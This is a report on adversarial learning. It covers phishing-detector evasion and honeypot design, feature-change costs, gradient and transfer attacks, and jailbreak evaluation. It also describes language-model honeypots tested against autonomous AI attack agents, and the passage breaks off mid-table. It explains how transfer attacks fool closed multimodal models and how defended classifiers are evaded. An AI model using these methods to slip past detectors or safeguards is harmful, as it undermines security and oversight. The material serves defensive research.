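# Making deceptive inputs with adversarial learning, and how the cost of changing features limits it

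## What is a deceptive input, and who makes one?

A deceptive input is an object that someone has altered or generated so that a person or computer program mistakes it for something else. Most examples come from computer security, where criminals disguise harmful things as harmless and network defenders disguise worthless things as valuable. Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that studies how to produce and withstand such inputs. What its methods can achieve depends a good deal on the cost of changing each property that the person or program examines.

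A phishing site copies a login page, such as a bank's or a shop's, to collect passwords. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that classify sites by thirty properties, which Mohammad and McCluskey recorded for 11,055 sites in *Phishing Websites* (2012). The properties include the length of the web address, the state of the security certificate, the age of the domain and the amount of traffic. Each is scored −1 if it is typical of phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it is typical of a legitimate site. If the detector flags the page, the phisher can install a free certificate and point the page's links to more reputable sites within a day. The phisher can't make a new domain two years old, and waiting for it to age doesn't help, since Allagan and colleagues cite measurements in which the median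 phishing campaign lasted under 21 hours. So the phisher changes the properties that can be changed easily, leaves the domain alone, and stops when the detector accepts the page.

The other case is a honeypot, a fake computer that a defender puts on a network for intruders to find. An intruder who attacks it wastes effort and gives away tools and methods. A chapter by Mohammad Sujan Miah and colleagues in *Cyber Deception* (Bao, Tambe and Wang, 2023) compares a default honeypot with a default real machine. The honeypot has an obsolete operating system, some extra open ports and two running processes, while the real machine has a current system and ten processes. The honeypot answers in 1 millisecond, compared with 0.2 for the real machine. Every exploit works on the honeypot, compared with 40% on the real machine, and such a high success rate could make an intruder suspicious.

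Careful intruders look for signs that a machine is a honeypot. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a scanning tool like nmap can show that a machine's network traffic does not fit the operating system it advertises. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, mentions smaller slips, such as a command line where the tab key fails to complete a word. A honeypot can also stand out from the machines around it, and *An Attack-Driven Incident Response and Defense System (ADIRDS)* (2025) warns against a Windows 7 honeypot at a company that runs Windows 10. Closing a few ports takes the defender minutes. Running a complete, genuine operating system instead of an imitation is the most convincing remedy, but it takes longer.

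Both cases involve an object with features, meaning measurable properties. One party can change some of these features at a cost, and another judges the object by them. In phishing, the attacker disguises the object and the defender's software judges it, whereas the defender disguises a honeypot and the attacker judges it. Because attacker and defender can each play either role, this report names the parties by what they do. The *deceiver* changes features, and the *observer* is the person or program that judges the object by them.

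Three terms are narrower than *deceptive input*. *Evasion* means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained detector misses it. Tampering with the detector's training data is a different attack, called poisoning. A *decoy* is a fake object, such as a honeypot, file or user account, that a defender places to attract or confuse an intruder. An *adversarial example* is an input built on purpose to make a machine-learning model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue for this broad definition over the common one, which covers only slightly altered copies of ordinary inputs. They add that people also fall for disguises and camouflage. A honeypot that fools a human intruder is a deceptive input but, strictly speaking, not an adversarial example.

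### Features, scores and prices

A *feature vector*, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), lists an object's features in a fixed order. A *classifier* is a rule that assigns a label, such as "phishing" or "legitimate", to every feature vector. Most classifiers compute a number, the *score*, and then compare it with a fixed *threshold*. For example, Allagan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

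A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a classifier might use three features, the certificate (weight 3), the page's links (weight 2) and the domain's age (weight 4), and accept a site when the total is above 0. These weights are invented, but the costs of changing features below come from Allagan and colleagues' basic schedule, which assigns one unit to a change the phisher can finish within a day and four units to one that needs weeks of outside accumulation. A new phishing site starts at −1 on all three features.

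| Change to the site | Cost | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −9 | Flagged |
| Certificate raised to +1 | 2 | −3 | Flagged |
| Domain age raised to +1 | 8 | −1 | Flagged |
| Certificate and links raised to +1 | 4 | +1 | Accepted |

The most informative feature is the domain's age, and the phisher never touches it. Two lighter features together outweigh it at half the price.

The *modification cost* is what the deceiver gives up to change a feature from one value to another, and the cost of a whole disguise is here the sum of these costs. It can be money, time or lost function. Lowd and Meek (2005) observe in *Adversarial Learning* that a spammer who deletes the product's name from an advertisement probably gives up more than one who deletes most other words. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change, as Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) note in *Adversarial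 Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. For example, an established domain takes years to build up but no effort to abandon.

The *budget* is the most that the deceiver will spend on one object. The *feasible set* contains every version of the object that the deceiver could really produce, whatever the cost. The two are easy to confuse because an impossible change can be written as a change of infinite cost, as Allagan and colleagues do in a stricter cost schedule. Under that schedule, a young domain can reach 0 but never +1, which leaves 18 of the example's 27 conceivable vectors feasible. A budget of 4 reaches ten of the 18, counting the unaltered site, and exactly one of those ten gets past the classifier. A larger budget would reach more of the 18 but none of the other nine.

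Researchers also distinguish the *feature space*, which contains the vectors, from the *problem space*, which contains the web pages, programs or machines the vectors are computed from. The deceiver has to work in the problem space, because a vector that scores well is useless if no working phishing page has those features. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes a related difficulty for defenders who build decoys, which is that they can set some attributes directly, while the observer only infers others. For example, a defender can change which operating system a server advertises. But an intruder has to guess how important the server is to the business from its files, traffic and neighbours, so the defender must change those.

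### What the deceiver knows

The phisher in the table knew the classifier's weights, but real deceivers seldom do. How much they know determines which methods they can use. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide knowledge of a classifier into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A *white-box* deceiver knows all four. This is a strong assumption, used mainly to find out how badly a system could fail.

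A *black-box* deceiver lacks the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see what comes back. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks that use the model's scores from attacks that get only its final labels. The difference is considerable. With scores, the phisher who upgrades the certificate sees −9 become −3 and knows to carry on in that direction. With labels alone the answer is "flagged" before and "flagged" after. (*Gray-box* covers whatever lies between the extremes, such as knowing the features but not the parameters.)

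A deceiver who gets no useful answers from the target can train a *substitute model* on similar data, build an input that fools the substitute, and hope that it fools the target too. Security people call this a transfer attack. It may be the only option against what *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls invisible systems, where an outsider may not learn whether the classifier reacted, or learns only after a long and unpredictable delay.

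Attackers rarely know nothing about their target, so Biggio and Roli are right to be suspicious of the phrase "zero knowledge". Someone who attacks a malware detector must have some idea of which changes could matter. If the detector monitors what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs will achieve nothing. Allagan and colleagues assume similarly limited knowledge. Their phisher knows roughly which website features detectors use and which are easy to change, but has no access to the model's parameters, training data or scores.

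A defender who builds honeypots is usually worse off, because no one can send trial honeypots to an unknown intruder and learn how the intruder judged each one. But the defender can often get the intruder's tools. According to *SoK*, Niels Provos, who created the early honeypot system Honeyd, adjusted its outgoing packets so that they would hold up against the scanner nmap. In effect, he used nmap as a substitute model of the observer.

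### When the observer adapts

So far we have assumed that the observer does not adapt. This may be true of a phishing detector for a while, but an intruder who knows that honeypots exist will choose targets with the defender's tricks in mind, and the defender will anticipate this. Game theory models such situations mathematically. It gives each player a *payoff*, a number for how well that player does under each combination of actions. When changing features has a cost, the deceiver's natural payoff is the gain from success minus that cost. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

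Consider a network with one real machine and one honeypot. One looks modern and the other obsolete, and the intruder can attack only one. The defender either leaves the looks alone, so that the real machine is the modern-looking one, or swaps them. (Swapping is *two-sided deception*: the defender makes the fake machine look real and also the real machine look fake.) In an illustration from the chapter in Bao and colleagues, an attacker gains 10 by hitting a real machine and loses 5 by hitting a honeypot. With those numbers, the intruder's payoffs are:

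| | Intruder attacks the modern-looking machine | Intruder attacks the obsolete-looking machine |
|---|---|---|
| Defender leaves the looks alone | +10 | −5 |
| Defender swaps the looks | −5 | +10 |

The defender loses whatever the intruder gains, and vice versa, so this is a *zero-sum game*. In every cell of the table, one player could gain by switching. If the defender never swaps the machines' looks, the intruder's best response is to attack the modern-looking machine. The defender should then swap, the intruder should then switch targets, and the cycle repeats. The solution is a *mixed strategy*, a random choice with set probabilities. If the defender swaps with probability p, the intruder gains 10 − 15p on average by attacking the modern-looking machine and 15p − 5 by attacking the other. Both equal 2.5 at p = ½, so swapping at random cuts the defender's expected loss from 10 to 2.5.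 By the same reasoning, the intruder should attack each machine with probability ½. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*.

The analysis so far assumed that disguise has no cost. In the same illustration, changing a feature costs 3 on the real machine and 1 on the honeypot, so suppose a swap costs 4. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the intruder does not gain what the defender spends on swapping. The defender still swaps half the time, since only an even chance keeps the intruder indifferent between the machines, but the expected loss rises to 4.5. The intruder now attacks the modern-looking machine 19 times in 30. If the intruder attacked it only half the time, the defender would do better never to swap. Above a cost of 15, the defender never swaps, although swapping is still feasible, and the intruder always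 attacks the real machine.

The order of moves can also matter. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits first, and the other sees the commitment before responding. A company that deploys a phishing detector is roughly in the first player's position, since phishers can study the detector before they act. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an observer gains a lot from the opposite order, because if the deceiver settles on a fixed procedure first, the observer can collect its products and train a new model on them. In the honeypot game without costs, a defender who must commit to one fixed arrangement that the intruder can learn loses 10. A defender who commits to a coin toss and hides only the outcome still limits the loss to 2.5.

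### How costs dropped out of the field and came back

Modification costs were part of this research almost from the beginning. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which each feature the spammer changes has a cost. A year later Lowd and Meek asked how a spammer who can only query a filter finds a low-cost message that passes. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently constructed adversarial examples using gradients, which show how a score responds to small changes in the input. Szegedy's group fooled image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. Changing a pixel has no obvious cost, and the invisibility of the changes attracted the most attention, so researchers began limiting the mathematical distance between the altered input and the original. According to Kireev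 and colleagues, they largely abandoned costs in the process. But many deceivers have no reason to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter; the viewers can see the cropping and do not mind. For fraud detection, distance hardly makes sense at all. Kireev and colleagues ask whether switching a transaction from an Android phone to an iPhone is an imperceptible change. There is no good answer, but it is possible to say what the switch costs the fraudster. Apruzzese and colleagues consider costs for a practical reason. They argue that any attacker with enough resources eventually succeeds, so the purpose of a security measure is to make success more expensive.

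## How does a learning method turn an input into one that fools a classifier?

Image researchers stopped assigning costs to feature changes and instead limited the distance between the original input and the altered one. A classifier receives a picture as a feature vector, with one feature for each colour value of each pixel. The most common limit requires every change in δ, the list of changes to those features, to be at most ε in either direction. An ε of 8/255 means that each colour value, which normally runs from 0 to 255, can move up or down by at most 8 levels. This is an odd cost schedule, because changes up to ε are free, larger ones are impossible, and changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

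The other ingredient is the *loss*, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong a classifier with parameters θ is about an input x whose correct label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attack leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

A solution makes the classifier as wrong as possible, whatever label it then gives. A deceiver who wants a particular label minimises the loss for that label instead. With only two labels, such as "phishing" and "legitimate", the two problems are the same.

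### Following the gradient

Trying every δ is hopeless even for a tiny picture. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇ₓL, offers a shortcut. It lists how fast the loss rises as each feature rises, and anyone who has the model can compute the whole list in one pass, with the procedure that also drives training. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses only the signs:

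x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The method raises each feature by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. Every pixel changes by the full ε, since changing it less has no benefit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images and a neural network 89.4%, although people could still read the digits.

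The weakness of the method is that it computes the gradient once, at the original input, and the gradient may be different a short distance away. *Projected gradient descent* takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

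Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any feature outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 and may change by at most 8 levels, in steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then keeps it at 108. If the gradient's sign flips at 104 because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the pixel to 102, whereas the one-step method would have moved it straight to 108.

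The loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range, so the search could easily end on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, without outliers, so the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers by only 1.6 to 4.3 points more than a hundred steps of projected gradient descent did.

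### Why many small changes add up

For a linear classifier, the most effective change can be calculated exactly. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so if each feature can change by at most ε, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative raises the score most. Each feature then contributes ε times the size of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n features and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε · m · n.

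Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and the deceiver may change each by 0.01. Changing one feature moves the score by only 0.001, but changing all of them moves it by 1.0 if every change pushes the score in the same direction. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still be fooled by a deceiver who chooses the sign of each change.

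If only 50 of the features can be changed, the score moves by 0.05. To move it by 1.0, the deceiver would have to change each of the 50 by 0.2, twenty times the limit.

Images are about as favourable to the deceiver as any data can be, because they have many features and the deceiver can change all of them. The small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, have 3,072 features each. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, commonly take 150,528. The phishing data from the previous section has only thirty features, and the deceiver can't change some of them. A success rate measured on images is therefore poor evidence of how easily a phishing detector can be fooled.

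The phishing detector is still vulnerable. The phisher in the earlier example evaded it by changing two features with substantial weights, each from one end of the scale to the other. When an attacker can change only a few features, evasion relies on large changes to features that matter. A small ε rules out such changes by definition, even though the attacker may be able to make them easily.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear calculation explains the failures of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose input space divides into regions within which the output is exactly linear. An image and its fast-gradient version lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a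 random direction. So ε · m · n can't predict how far a deep network's score will move, though it does show why it helps an attacker so much to be able to change thousands of features freely.

### Attacking without the gradients

An attacker who can only submit inputs and see scores can still estimate the gradient by making a small change to one feature at a time and recording the effect on the score. This takes about 3,000 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 picture, so practical attacks use searches that need fewer queries.

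Reznik and colleagues used an evolutionary method. Each round draws 22 candidates at random, scores them with the classifiers, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the better candidates. The search stops after at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 candidates. They kept the candidate count this low by searching over 130 numbers that control an image generator, instead of over the pixels. They wanted to make new pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagree, not to disguise existing ones. But an attacker could use the same kind of search, because it needs only the classifiers' outputs.

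When a classifier returns only labels, a learning method has no score to guide its changes. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a method from 2018 that starts with an input that already has the label the deceiver wants and moves it in small steps towards the boundary between the classes. A phisher would begin with the features of a legitimate shop and gradually make them more like those of the phishing site, for as long as the detector kept accepting them.

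Operators can hinder both kinds of search by limiting the number of queries per user. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat, because a deceiver with a substitute model contacts the target only once, to deliver the finished input.

The linear example shows why an input made for one model can fool another. The deceiver needs only the signs of the target's weights. Suppose a substitute has the right sign for 800 of the 1,000 features and the wrong sign for 200. The score still moves by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Models that learn the same task from similar data will often agree on that many signs, but not always. Mądry and colleagues tried several substitutes against a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered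 images correctly, and 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients. With a separately trained copy as the substitute, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had gone through only ordinary training, it was 86.0%, so the attack achieved almost nothing. (Fenaux and colleagues, who ran nine attacks on 181 models, also found that substitutes work better when they match the target in being defended or undefended.)

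Transfer attacks also work on current commercial systems. The usual targets are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of images and altered the first of each pair so that a model would mistake it for the second. The average success rate was 66.7% across three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack.

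These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that requires a similarity of at least 0.9 to the target. On that test, the best attack succeeded 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.4, 4.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, all in their reasoning modes. Average similarity was still between 0.42 and 0.61, which may be enough to hide what a picture shows but too low to make the model identify one specific thing in it.

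### Training on the attacks

The main defence uses the same search. *Adversarial training* teaches a classifier on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the deceiver's problem from the start of this section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The program alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it alters the images with a few steps of projected gradient descent against the current model, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies treating the altered images as fixed while adjusting θ. Its conditions don't quite hold for neural networks, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily in the experiments.

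If the loss ends up small for every permitted δ, no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee is stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it covers only the permitted changes. For example, training a copyright filter against pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not teach it to recognize cropped pictures.

Adversarial training also depends on how well its inner search works. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast-gradient examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that when ε is large, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow set of examples that one step produces and have no resistance to attacks that take several steps. Training methods that use little compute have never fully solved this problem. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast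 configuration still collapsed in half of its training runs. A safeguard prevented the collapse in all four runs that used it, and the networks then classified 50.45% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at ε = 8/255. A multi-step method did better but used several times as much compute.

A network also needs to be bigger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against projected gradient descent, some gave every image the same label.

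### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers, all tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys its 186 entries, the newest from 2024. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes attacks that use full access to the parameters of LLaVA, an open multimodal model that answers questions about pictures.

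| Model and task | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, top of RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, top of RobustBench | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| LLaVA, standard | 8/255 | 54.5% | 0% | Malik and colleagues |
| LLaVA, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 49.4% | 30.2% | Malik and colleagues |

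Some ImageNet models outside the ranking do better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a model with a billion parameters on a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* raised the accuracy slightly, to 71.54%. Malik and colleagues give the limit used in training such models as 4/255.

Making a classifier more robust makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared the defended classifiers with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design. On average, the defended ones were 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Someone who expects few attacks may reasonably choose an undefended classifier.

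Adversarial training alone cut the standard LLaVA model's accuracy on unaltered images from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero. Further adversarial training helped only after Malik and colleagues replaced the model's image-processing part with one that had already undergone adversarial training on images and captions from the web.

Classifiers probably can't reach perfect accuracy at these limits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from models of different sizes and predicted that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%. A small test with people suggested that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some images no longer match their labels after changes of 8/255, which are supposed to be harmless.

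High scores within the limit also don't mean that a model classifies pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues showed people their generated pictures with two labels to choose from. Seventeen robust ImageNet models that weren't used to make the pictures matched the participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The four models used to make the pictures had to average 50%, which is chance, because each picture gets different labels from a pair of them, and exactly one of the two can match any given answer.

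### Has the problem become harder?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has moved on from a problem it never solved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, a limit on the changes and a gradient to follow. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, has none of these. "Harmful" has no formal definition, the attacker may write anything, and text is made of separate words, so the attacker can't take small steps along a gradient. Rando and colleagues observe that people still found stronger attacks than automatic searches did.

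Defence by adversarial training also needs a good inner search for the worst input. If no program can find that input, developers can train only against attacks they already know. Evaluation is also less reliable, because the judge of whether an answer is harmful is often another language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack, and because companies update commercial models without announcing it.

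Even for images, evaluation is easy to get wrong. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered pictures. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents can break published image defences, relies on this. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a defence, because a better attack may exist. For example, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) presents a defence that processes each image before classification. It raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack, but by only 2 to 6 points under a more compute-intensive version that accounts for the defence's randomness.

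Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the new problems are harder because they are the real ones, and distance limits were only a stand-in. This is a fair defence of the change of subject, but it doesn't make progress easier to measure. Another is that jailbreaks should be simpler to prevent, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

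A third reply is that newer models are harder to attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since small GPT-5 models resisted its transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models did. Rando and colleagues would call this progress against typical attacks, which can leave the worst case unchanged. Their objection seems right here, because an attack's failure to transfer from one substitute model is weak evidence of how a better attack would perform.

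However, progress on the old image problem has been real but slow. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.3% in 2024, even though the later model was given a stronger test.

Success in fooling a phishing or fraud detector is as easy to define as it is for an image classifier, since the detector either accepts the input or flags it. But many of the features are discrete, as words are. A site's certificate score cannot move from −1 to −0.99, so a gradient can indicate which feature to change but not a small change that the phisher could make.

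## How are decoys generated so that they pass for real?

An evasion attack alters an existing object, but a defender who wants several hundred honeypots has to make whole machines. These should differ from one another as real machines do, or an intruder who recognises one will recognise them all. The defender can copy the configurations of real machines, but that means collecting many of them and keeping them up to date. It may be easier to train a program on real configurations and have it generate new ones.

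### Two networks trained against each other

The classic method is the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks. The *generator*, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a fake object, G(z). The *discriminator*, D, is a classifier that receives real and fake objects and gives each object x a probability D(x) of being real. Both train on one objective:

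minimise over G the maximum over D of { average of log D(x) over real objects + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z }.

The total is high when D(x) is near 1 for real objects and near 0 for fakes. The program alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the total and adjusting the generator to lower it. The discriminator's gradient shows how each fake should change to look more real, and the program uses this to correct the generator's parameters. An evasion attack uses the same kind of gradient to improve a single input, whereas this method improves the generator, which can keep making fakes after training ends.

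For any given generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. Let r(x) be the frequency of x among real objects and g(x) its frequency among generated ones. Then x contributes r(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the total. This is highest where r(x)/D(x) = g(x)/(1 − D(x)), so

D*(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + g(x)).

If 3% of real machines and 1% of generated ones have a certain configuration, D* is 0.75 for that configuration, and the generator can improve by producing it more often. If the generator matches the real frequencies exactly, D* is ½ for every object and the discriminator can only guess.

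In *HoneyGAN Pots*, Gabrys, Silva and Bilinski (2024) applied the method to honeypots. They encoded the configurations of 378,973 devices from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, as grids of zeros and ones. Each grid records a device's operating system and the service, if any, on each of thirty common ports. They used a GAN variant whose discriminator gives a score instead of a probability, and updated the discriminator three times for every generator update.

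The generated configurations were less varied than real ones. Among 5,000 generated ones, 1,209 were distinct, compared with 2,844 among 5,000 real ones, and about half matched a real configuration exactly. Gabrys and colleagues then used Honeyd to build honeypots from the generated configurations and tested them with Checkpot, a tool that scores how well a honeypot is set up. The honeypots' average score was 491.6. Honeypots with configurations copied from real devices scored 504.9, and another publicly available honeypot scored 60. By Checkpot's scoring, then, the generated configurations were nearly as good as copied ones. But both sets of machines were Honeyd honeypots, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would pass for real.

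### The limit set by features that cannot change

The formula for D* also shows how accurate any observer could be at best. Suppose there are as many fakes as real objects, and the observer judges one at a time. The best rule is to call x real whenever r(x) is larger than g(x). This rule is right with probability ½ Σₓ max(r(x), g(x)).

The *total variation distance*, TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is half the sum of |r(x) − g(x)| over all x, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so

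best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

TV also limits how informative any single test can be, because the share of fakes the test catches minus the share of real objects it wrongly flags is never more than TV.

If the defender can't change some of the features, an observer can look only at those and ignore the rest. The total variation distance (TV) between real objects and decoys over all features is therefore at least the TV over the fixed features. This sets a minimum for the best observer's accuracy, however well a generator imitates the other features.

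In an invented example, a fingerprint in the network traffic that the defender can't remove appears on 90% of decoys and 10% of real machines. TV for this feature is 0.8, so the intruder's best accuracy is at least 90%. The intruder reaches 90% by treating every machine with the fingerprint as a decoy and every other machine as real.

Weaker clues add up, as small pixel changes do. An intruder who judges by one feature that appears on 60% of decoys and 40% of real machines is right only 60% of the time. With 25 such independent features, an intruder who follows the majority of them is right about 85% of the time.

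The limit matters less if the defender can make many decoys. In the fingerprint example, with equal numbers of decoys and real machines, a machine without the fingerprint is real nine times in ten. With nine decoys for every real machine, it is real only half the time. That is better than the one-in-ten chance an intruder would have by ignoring the fingerprint, but it is still a poor chance for someone who needs to avoid setting off an alarm.

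### Changing the real machines, and faking traffic

Since TV depends on both distributions, the defender can also reduce it by changing the real machines. If half of them carried the fingerprint, TV for that feature would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the accuracy it guarantees would fall from 90% to 70%. Bao and colleagues use the Feature Selection Game to analyse this two-sided deception for machines with a few features. For objects with so many features that the game can't be solved, Mohammad Sujan Miah developed an adversarial-learning method that disguises both fake and real samples. The classifier trained this way can also serve as a detector that works against such disguises. However, a real machine has to keep doing its job while it looks fake, so its feasible set is smaller than a decoy's.

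Network traffic is easier to fake than a machine if the intruder only listens. *Optimizing Vulnerability-Driven Honey Traffic Using Game Theory* (2020) describes Snaz, a system that sends *honey traffic*, meaning fake exchanges between hosts that don't exist. These exchanges can include the messages in which servers announce their software, so an eavesdropper seems to see a server with a known vulnerability. No legitimate user has a reason to contact the invented server, so any attempt exposes the intruder. But once the intruder connects, something has to respond, and the intruder can examine features that the traffic didn't show.

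In Miah's game model of honey traffic, the defender's best strategy is to send more fake traffic for the most important vulnerabilities. Choosing the amounts carefully helps most when fake traffic has a moderate cost. Machine learning can help produce this traffic. *SPADE* (2025) mentions a neural network for tabular data that generates realistic NetFlow records, which summarise who contacted whom on a network.

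### Decoys run by language models

An intruder who logs in to a honeypot expects it to answer commands. Simple honeypots return canned responses, which soon give them away. More elaborate ones run a real operating system, which an intruder might take over. A language model can instead generate what a real system would have printed, based on the commands so far, without running any of them.

This makes the honeypot safe but leaves it with features that no text can disguise. *SoK* lists four such features: open ports, packet characteristics, response times and the effects of commands. For example, a model can output a message that a download succeeded, but an intruder who controls the server will notice that no request arrived. Unless the defender adds real components, the total-variation limit applies to these features however good the model's text is.

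*VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test with people, in which 89 attackers each randomly received either a real Ubuntu system or a command line simulated by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. They had to try to steal the key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being noticed, then say which kind of system they had attacked. About 30% of those who had attacked the simulation thought it was real. Overall accuracy was about 85% if everyone in the other group recognised the real system, and lower if some mistook it for a fake. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so a newer model might fool more people.

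*SoK* covers several smaller tests. In one, nearly 80% of 18 people found a language-model honeypot more realistic than a conventional version of it, although that is an easier standard than passing for a real machine. In a three-week deployment on the internet, attackers entered an average of 5.83 commands per session on the best language-model honeypot and 2.96 on Cowrie, a widely used conventional one. These averages exclude scanning scripts, which accounted for 99.2% of all activity. A longer session may also mean only that a script ran further before a command failed. Other systems have been tested only in the laboratory, such as *LLMHoney* (2025), which reports results for 138 commands.

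*SoK* concludes that simulation won't fool skilled people and is wasted on simple scripts, and that its natural targets are AI agents that attack on their own. Most of the 2026 tests use such agents.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive language models imitate 16 web applications. Four AI agents attacked them, each with a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password. The agents were told that they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave. On average, the agents sent 78.5 requests to the language-model honeypots and 30.7 to honeypots with fixed rules. They recognised the language-model honeypots 24% of the time, and the rule-based ones far more often. One agent, Gemini CLI, also reported many real applications as honeypots.

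Vero and colleagues also tried giving the honeypots more ambitious instructions:

| Instruction to the honeypot | Requests per attack | Recognised as a honeypot | Functional tests passed |
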